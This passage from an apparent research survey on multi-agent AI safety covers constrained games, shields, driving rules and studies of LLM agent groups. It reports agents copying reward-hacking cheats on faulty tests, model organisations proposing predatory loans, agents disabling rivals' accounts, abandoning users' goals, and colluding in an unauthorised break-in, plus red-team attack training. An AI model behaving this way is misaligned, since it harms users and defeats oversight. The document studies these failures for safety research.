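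A shared random signal restores the averaging. If one coin toss decides which of the two arrangements applies at each step, each agent still goes 52.5% of the time, but the collision rate is 5%. In Alatur and colleagues' game, using a coin toss to decide whether both agents choose A or both choose B earns the full 3.5 at a cost of 0.5. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, prove that strong duality holds in general for such equilibria, called correlated equilibria. Their algorithm finds one efficiently, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so researchers expect no efficient method for games in general. The bound on the algorithm's violation of the limits shrinks only as 1/√T over T iterations, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations. The algorithm produces a safe policy by the end of training but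 does not ensure safety during training.

The table compares the arrangements for the crossing.

| Arrangement | How often each agent goes | Collision rate | What it requires of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respond to the latest estimate** | 10% and 50% in turn | 13% on average | A fixed policy, which it doesn't have |
| **Never exceed 5%** | 5% | 0.25%, and at most 5% against anyone | Nothing |
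| **Allow for changes of up to 0.1** | 17.9% | 3.2% | A speed limit |
| **Best equal independent policies** | 22.4% | 5% | Staying at 22.4% |
| **Shared coin** | 52.5% | 5% | Obeying the coin |
| **Strict turns** | 50% | 0% | Keeping to its turns |

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, try to restore duality for Nash equilibria by adding the condition that, whatever the others do, each agent has some policy that brings the cost below the limit by some margin. Their theorem seems too strong as stated. In Alatur and colleagues' game, either agent can bring the cost to zero by always choosing A, so the condition holds, yet duality fails. The theorem may hold for policies that the agents draw jointly, since Feng and colleagues' algorithm picks one of its past joint policies at random.

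The condition is still useful by itself, because an agent that meets it can restore safety alone. Feng and colleagues check it by treating all the other agents as one opponent that tries to maximize the cost. The cleaner meets the condition at the crossing because it can always wait. It would fail the condition if the courier could hit it even while it was standing still.

### Learning one agent at a time

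Agents can learn within coupled limits in potential games, where one function Φ tracks every agent's gains, as in Overman and Bayati's oversight game. Alatur and colleagues' algorithm starts from a joint policy known to be safe. In each round, every agent finds its best change within the limits, assuming the others stay as they are. Only the agent with the largest gain then makes its change. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2. Each change raises Φ by more than ε/2, so if Φ can vary by at most 10 and ε is 0.1, there are at most 200 changes.

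The joint policy stays within the limit throughout because the agents never change their policies at the same time. This also ends the cycle, but the agent that moves first gets most of the crossing. If both agents start at 10%, the first to move rises to 50% and the other is then stuck at 10%.

Safety during learning also takes more data. If the agents can query a simulator in any state, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε³. If they have to explore the real environment safely, it grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 8. The bound for safe exploration needs additional assumptions, including a safe policy to start from. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) presents an algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium without requiring agents to take turns. But both algorithms assume that every agent runs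 them, and a courier from another firm may not wait for its turn to learn.

### Small steps for the whole group

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended constrained policy updates to teams with a shared reward. Their method, MACPO, relies on a bound on how much agent i's expected cost can rise when the team changes from the joint policy π to π′:

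Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(πᵢ′) + ν Σ D(πₕ, πₕ′), summed over all the agents h.

Lᵢ is the change agent i predicts from its own new policy if the other agents keep their old ones. D measures how far an agent's policy has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new action probabilities in the state where they differ most. The factor ν is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest amount by which a single action can change agent i's expected cost.

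A single agent controls the only term in the sum, but when there are several agents, each one's safety also depends on how far the others move. Suppose γ is 0.9 and M is 0.1, so ν is 36. An agent with a cost of 0.03 and a limit of 0.05 has 0.02 to spare. Even if its own update is predicted to leave its cost unchanged, the team's total movement can't exceed 0.02/36, or about 0.00056. An agent that uses this whole allowance can raise the probability of an action from 10% to about 11%. If ten agents share it equally, each can go only to about 10.3%.

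Such steps are tiny, but they prevent the cycle at the crossing. A jump from 10% to 50% has a divergence of about 0.37, so two such jumps would add more than 26 to the bound. (Gu and colleagues define each agent's cost by the state and its own action, so in their model a collision would have to appear as a cost in the state that follows.)

Gu and colleagues proved that if every agent follows the procedure, the team's reward never falls and every agent's cost stays within its limit at every iteration. In their tests on simulated robots, MACPO and a simpler Lagrangian version consistently met the limits and earned rewards comparable to those of methods without limits. But the practical version uses approximations, because nobody can check in every state how far a neural network's policy has moved. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that because of sampling errors and these approximations, the limits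 aren't guaranteed to hold on every trajectory, and that MACPO includes a recovery step for when no update satisfies them. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method also requires a lot of computation.

The bound itself holds for any change of policies, including those of agents that don't run MACPO. This suggests a way to allow for outsiders whose policies change slowly. If those policies move by at most 0.0003 in total between updates, the team can keep its cost 36 × 0.0003, or about 0.011, below the limit. But the team can't enforce that maximum, and the bound is useless if an outsider suddenly switches policy.

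Newer methods mostly either make learning easier by assuming less interaction between agents or adapt to change after detecting it. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) assumes that agents share a limit but don't affect one another's states, as when several buildings draw on the same power grid, which excludes robots in a corridor. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) tightens an agent's limits when conditions are likely to change faster than it can adapt, and reports fewer violations than with fixed limits. This should help when other agents' behavior drifts, but it is less clear that it helps when they are reacting to the agent's own caution.

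### Shields for several agents

A central shield checks the joint action of all the agents and corrects it if it is unsafe. This works as long as one system can observe and control every agent, but the number of situations it must cover grows quickly with the number of agents. Four robots on a grid of 100 squares have up to 100 million combinations of positions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) therefore also tests factored shields, each of which covers whichever agents are in one part of the environment. With factored shields, one learning method had no collisions in any of four gridworlds, and its policies were about as good as with a central shield. Factored shields also worked in tests with four agents, which were too large for a central shield. In one of those tests, agents without a shield earned more reward but collided more often.

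Giving each agent its own shield is harder. The opening example in Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has the same structure as the crossing. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A shield that permits an action only if it is safe against every choice by the other agent will never permit 1, so at the crossing both agents would wait forever. In three of the paper's six test environments, no set of independent shields could satisfy the safety rule.

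Adalat and colleagues solve this with a contract that gives each agent an obligation the others may rely on. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1's shield can permit 1. Before training, a program checks that the obligations together imply the overall safety rule, and that each agent always has a permitted action that keeps everyone's obligations intact. During training, another algorithm switches between approved contracts to find the ones that bring the most reward. It switches only between episodes, so safety isn't compromised. In the largest environments, the program considered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390.

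In one of the test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a route back at all times until it reaches the goal. If the other two might step off their plates at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. Once they are obliged to stay until the runner reaches the goal, its shield can let it through.

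Contracts therefore restore the shields' safety guarantee when every member of the group runs its approved shield. The theorem doesn't cover outsiders or members whose shields have failed. To guard against those, an agent has to go back to a shield that is safe whatever the others do.

### Safety against any behaviour

Such a shield can work well if there is enough room. In a gridworld from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal without an adversary catching it. An agent with a shield that assumed the worst of the adversary quickly learned the task and kept avoiding capture. An agent without the shield never learned to escape, and the adversary kept catching it throughout training. The cautious shield improved performance here because it let the agent concentrate on the task.

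In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) aim for worst-case safety without a known model. The agent maximises its worst-case return while keeping its worst-case cost within a limit. Duality fails here too, but for a different reason: the opponent behaviour that most reduces the agent's return may not be the behaviour that most harms its safety, so no single opponent represents both. Their algorithm instead applies a heavy fixed penalty to any amount over the limit and none to policies within it.

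They also measure violations more strictly than usual, by not letting safe rounds cancel out unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.13, the two agents that alternate between collision rates of 0.25 and 0.01 would not violate it on the usual measure, because their average is 0.13. The stricter measure counts the 0.12 by which they exceed the limit in every second round.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average violation shrinks to zero over time, though the bound grows exponentially with episode length. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, their agent kept its cost below the limit of 30, while a similar agent without the constraint exceeded it from about episode 1,000. However, the guarantee requires the algorithm to choose the adversary's policy as well as the agent's in each episode. That is possible in a simulator, but a real opponent chooses its own policy, and learning against one that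 adapts can be impossibly slow.

In crowded places, worst-case safety can stop an agent from doing anything. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot predicts where each pedestrian might walk, and the further ahead it looks, the more space those predictions cover. *L2B* (2020) explains that once there are enough people, the robot judges every path forward unsafe and either stops or takes a long detour.

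*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person is going. Two people walking side by side towards the robot may fill a corridor, so if the robot correctly predicts their present course, it finds no gap. But they would step aside if the robot kept moving, as people do for each other. In the terms used for the four grades, a robot that freezes here has treated responsive agents as fixed ones. It needs a model of how it and the pedestrians jointly avoid each other.

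Here the mistake makes the robot too cautious, whereas at the crossing the same mistake caused collisions. But correcting it makes the robot's safety depend on people's cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where a robot would get stuck and steers it away from those areas, without assuming that people will cooperate. It is meant for moderate crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid entirely without people's help. The robot in *L2B* can ask pedestrians to clear a path, which works only if they listen.

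### Rules of the road

Human drivers avoid both problems by relying on rules. A driver with a green light doesn't plan for cross traffic to run the red. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical version of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says RSS would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed it. The rules allow assertive driving but not aggressive driving.

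The gap one car keeps behind another shows how such a rule can work. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. The rear car travels 20 metres during a one-second reaction time, then another 50 while braking at a gentler 4 metres per second squared. It therefore needs a gap of 70 − 25 = 45 metres.

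The rear car stops in time whether the front car is following a fixed rule, learning, or trying to cause a crash. The calculation needs only a limit on how hard the front car can brake, which depends on its tyres and not on its policy. This part of the guarantee therefore survives all four grades of other agent. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

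In other situations, safety depends on how other drivers behave. If a third car cuts in 20 metres ahead and brakes hard, the rear car can't stop in time. A responsibility rule forbids cutting in so close. If the rear car had to be ready for this instead, it would have to slow down whenever another car was alongside, and it would freeze in heavy traffic. With the responsibility rule, the guarantee becomes "no collision unless somebody else breaks a rule", which has the same structure as a contract between shields. Unlike the blame assignment used for side effects, which divides a penalty after the harm, these duties apply in advance.

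The weakness of RSS is that learning agents don't automatically follow its rules. A car that learns by trial and error will cut in if that saves time and the other cars always brake. RSS limits the car that uses it, so it can establish who was responsible for a collision, but someone else has to make sure the other cars comply.

### Exploiting a cautious agent

An agent that keeps strictly to a safety limit can be easy to exploit. Suppose the cleaner at the crossing always goes with the highest probability the limit allows. If the courier goes at every step, instead of the 22.4% of steps it would get if they shared the crossing equally, the cleaner cuts back to 5%. The collision rate is 5% in both cases, so the cleaner's limit still holds, and the courier gains however much it dislikes collisions.

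Ganguly and colleagues describe the same thing in traffic, where other drivers may speed up to keep out a self-driving car that hesitates before merging into a busy lane. A shielded agent is vulnerable too, because anyone who can stand where all the agent's moves look unsafe can keep it from moving. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) add in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that safety rules can make cooperating agents more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.

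A hostile courier could also cause collisions by exploiting the delay in the cleaner's estimates. Suppose the courier goes 10% of the time until the cleaner settles at going 50% of the time, and then the courier goes at every step. If the cleaner updates its estimate with a step size of 0.1, the expected number of collisions over the next ten steps is about 1.7, while the limit allows 0.5. The courier can then go back to 10%, wait for the cleaner to return to 50%, and repeat the attack.

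The defences against these two forms of exploitation conflict with each other. To prevent the extra collisions, the cleaner should never go more than 5% of the time, whatever it has seen, but this gives a greedy courier the whole crossing. To stop the greedy courier, the cleaner would have to keep going when the courier does, as in Chicken, and deliberately break the limit by accepting more collisions until the courier learned to wait. A barrier that physically lets only one robot through at a time would avoid this dilemma, because neither robot could gain by being aggressive, but someone would have to install it and decide whose turn it is.

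## Testing trained agents together

A proof covers only agents that fit its definitions, and many of the proofs above assume things about outsiders that a designer can't enforce. Developers have to test whatever the proofs don't cover, and most tests examine one agent at a time. According to Anderson, the system cards that developers publish with new models contained almost no multi-agent evaluations as of August 2026. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for one Claude model.

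### A test in four stages

A fuller test measures the same safety quantity in four situations:

1. The agent works alone.
2. It works with partners whose policies stay fixed.
3. It works with partners that keep learning.
4. It works with a partner trained to influence it.

The tester reports the score at each stage and the gaps between them. For the cleaner at the crossing, which has a collision limit of 5%, the earlier calculations give these results:

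| Stage | What the courier does | Collision rate | Gap from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | There is no courier | 0% | |
| **Fixed** | Goes 10% of the time | 5% | 5 points |
| **Learning** | Adjusts to the cleaner while the cleaner adjusts to it | 13% on average | 8 points |
| **Trained to influence** | Waits until the cleaner is bold, then goes at every step | About 17% during a ten-step attack | 4 points |

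The cleaner passes the first two stages and fails the others. In the last stage, the collision rate drops below 5% between the courier's attacks, so a long-run average would hide much of the problem.

Tests should record the harm itself rather than the agent's own measure of it. A test of an impact measure should count the units left on the shelf, because the penalty can stay at zero while another agent does the damage. A test of deference could record the share of risky steps at which the agent waits for approval.

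Testing an agent alone reveals faults it already has, but rare ones are easy to miss. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 84 runs has a 43% chance of missing the problem. In a group of 256 such agents, at least one will misbehave in 92% of runs, even if the agents don't affect each other.

With fixed partners, a tester can repeat a situation exactly and change one thing at a time, but a pass shows only that the agent copes with those partners. The tester can also record how a learning partner's policy changed in one run and replay those changes in another. The replayed policy changes over time but doesn't adapt to the agent, so if the agent does worse with a partner that is still learning, the partner's adaptation is probably the reason.

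Agents that are still learning can settle into different habits from one run to the next, so the third stage needs many runs from different starting points. It also needs more than one measure. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that teams trained by reinforcement learning can earn nearly the same reward while coordinating very differently, for example in how often two agents choose the same task.

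Only the fourth stage searches for the worst case, and its result depends on how the attacker is trained. M-FOS, for example, beat LOLA only when its designers optimised it with a genetic algorithm, so a tester who had tried only PPO would have missed LOLA's weakness. Testers therefore can't conclude from a failed attack that an agent has no weakness, though a successful attack proves that it has one.

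### One model, alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups built from the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem that real companies had solved illegally, according to US regulators. Agents with different roles, such as research director or cost analyst, emailed each other and produced one proposal. In two other tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. Each consultancy task was run 15 times and each software task 50 times.

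In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. In a blog post on the study, Shen and colleagues report that a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. It declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. The organisation scored 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics. Its plan was to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that refinance automatically.

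Refusals account for only part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but leaving refusals out reduced the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also gave the organisations lower ethics scores, 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the wider problem. They ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

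With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on most tasks. The table shows how much lower the organisations' ethics scores were than the single agents'.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, single agents and organisations improved equally on the news task. On the other tasks, the organisations improved and the single agents hardly changed. If the new model were simply more cautious, both would have improved equally on every task, so it seems to have corrected something specific to working in groups.

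Newer models can still have this problem. On a similar sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues later found a large gap with the more capable Mythos Preview. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap for two OpenAI models, but that isn't necessarily good news. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and organisations of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

### How one cheat spreads

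*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

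When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing the 94% with the 7% overstates the effect of teammates. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The baseline therefore has to use the same instructions as the later stages. In an experiment that changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first accepted cheat still raised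 cheating from 44% to 96%.

Agents copied cheats far more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). A tester who used only cheats written by experimenters would have thought the problem much smaller.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these attempts in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Even a rejected cheat shows them working code that passes the faulty test.

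A larger experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in each network. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But Vaid didn't choose which other agents cheated, so some of this difference may have other causes, such as problems on which cheating is easier.

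Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In the networks, they held cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

These results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

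### Learning that lasts and learning that doesn't

The models in both studies had fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their behaviour changed because of the text in their context. This kind of learning differs from Q-learning, which permanently changes the learner's estimates, and is closer to how Weis and colleagues' agents adapted to an opponent within a single game.

This kind of adaptation can largely disappear when the context is removed. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

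A weight update can last much longer, and it affects every copy of the model that uses the new weights. If developers train a model on work that includes accepted cheats, the model might learn to cheat even when it works alone. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

A tester should therefore say which kind of learning the partners use in the third stage, and repeat the first stage afterwards with an empty context. If the agent still behaves differently than it did the first time, the change is in its weights or in something it has stored, such as a file of notes.

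### How the choice of partners can mislead

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch the lies by comparing reports that overlapped. When the rate was set higher, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But the liar never changed its behaviour, and a scout that built up trust and then lied when it mattered most would probably be harder to catch.

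In another test, four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, so they had to share what each alone knew. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent can do better on the first test by trusting others less, but that would make it do worse on the second. Testing with only honest or only dishonest partners will therefore favour gullible or suspicious agents.

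Testing an agent with copies of itself is convenient but unrepresentative. When 30 agents built on the same model started a software project together, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, so tests with copies may exaggerate how often all the agents fail at once. Such tests also can't reveal misunderstandings between agents built on different models.

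In one of these tests, three copies of a model received conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Each model went through 120 runs of up to four hours. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

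The truce rate alone overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved. In some runs, one agent locked the others out before making peace. In several others, the agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for, so agents can reach a truce without deferring to people.

### Groups that nobody planned

In 2026, agents that were supposed to act independently in tests found ways to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the best-known case, in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Anderson also describes copies of Mythos 5 that coordinated through public code repositories during safety testing.

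People disagree about whether the group made its members behave worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that, according to OpenAI, the message board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more willing to take risks. Anderson also thinks the group probably made matters worse, but notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway. It also let agents share attack methods, which would make a group more dangerous even if no member's intentions changed.

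Training may also have contributed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. If so, part of the change was in the weights before the agents made contact. An experiment in a sealed environment could separate the effects of training and contact by giving a random half of the agents access to a message board.

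A case at Google DeepMind looks more like Vaid's experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead.

### Training against an opponent that adapts

Developers can also train a model against an adaptive opponent. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that current safety training treats the user as a static environment, although real users adapt to the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method from Jaques's research group in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to provoke a harmful answer or an unnecessary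 refusal, and the defender responds. A separate model judges the result, and both roles learn through weight updates.

The judge scores each response to a prompt, giving −1 if the response is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The method comes with a theorem that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0, so the judge rates it safe.

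To prove this, suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But a defender that refused every request would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every prompt, however the attacker adapts. But the assumptions are demanding. Training has to reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The judge's score defines what is safe, so a harmful response counts as safe if the judge scores it wrongly. A refusal must also be safe in every case, much as Overman and Bayati's controller needs a default action that never does harm.

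The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, whereas language models usually choose among responses at random. Suppose the attacker's best prompt leads to a score of 0.2. On another prompt, the defender gives a good answer worth 0.8 with probability 70% and an unsafe one worth −1 with probability 30%. The average score is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.26, so the attacker has no reason to send that prompt, and the defender loses nothing by handling it badly. This can be a Nash equilibrium, but an ordinary user who sends the second prompt will get an unsafe answer 30% of the time.

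Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, make a similar criticism and use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the example above. They acknowledge that such an equilibrium generally can't be computed exactly for language models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the two sides without assuming that one side's gain equals the other's loss.

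Self-RedTeam helps but leaves models far from safe. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-14B model gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training against fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and training against an adapting attacker reduced it to 37%. On another set of jailbreaks, the two kinds of training performed about equally well. X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time after the adaptive training, down from 76%.

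The experiments also show why the opponents in a test should adapt. A defender trained on fixed attacks resisted them almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides kept learning. A tester who trains an attacker against a fixed copy of the agent may therefore find one weakness and miss several others.

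### How far the results bear on the formalisms

None of the models in these experiments computes an impact penalty, uses a safely interruptible learning rule or obeys the limits of a constrained MDP. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems about those methods. The shutdown experiments can't test the off-switch game's theorems either, because nobody designed those models to defer in the way the game describes.

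The results bear on what the theorems assume about other agents. The experiments show that a language model can respond strongly to what others do even when its weights are frozen, so it may not behave like a fixed agent. It can also change quickly. At the crossing, one repair relied on the courier changing its probability of going by at most 0.1 at a time, whereas Vaid's agents went from cheating 44% of the time to 96% after a single accepted cheat. A designer relying on such a limit would have to measure it for the particular models involved, and again whenever a new one joined.

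A direct test would put an agent that uses one of the formal methods through all four stages. Overman and Bayati's controller would suit this test because it already works with language models and its proof gives a clear prediction. A tester could replace the recorded saboteur from their experiment with a live one, then with one that keeps learning, and finally with one trained to wait until the penalty is low. The average loss should stay within the bound every time. If it doesn't, then probably either the default action wasn't harmless or the software didn't implement the method correctly.
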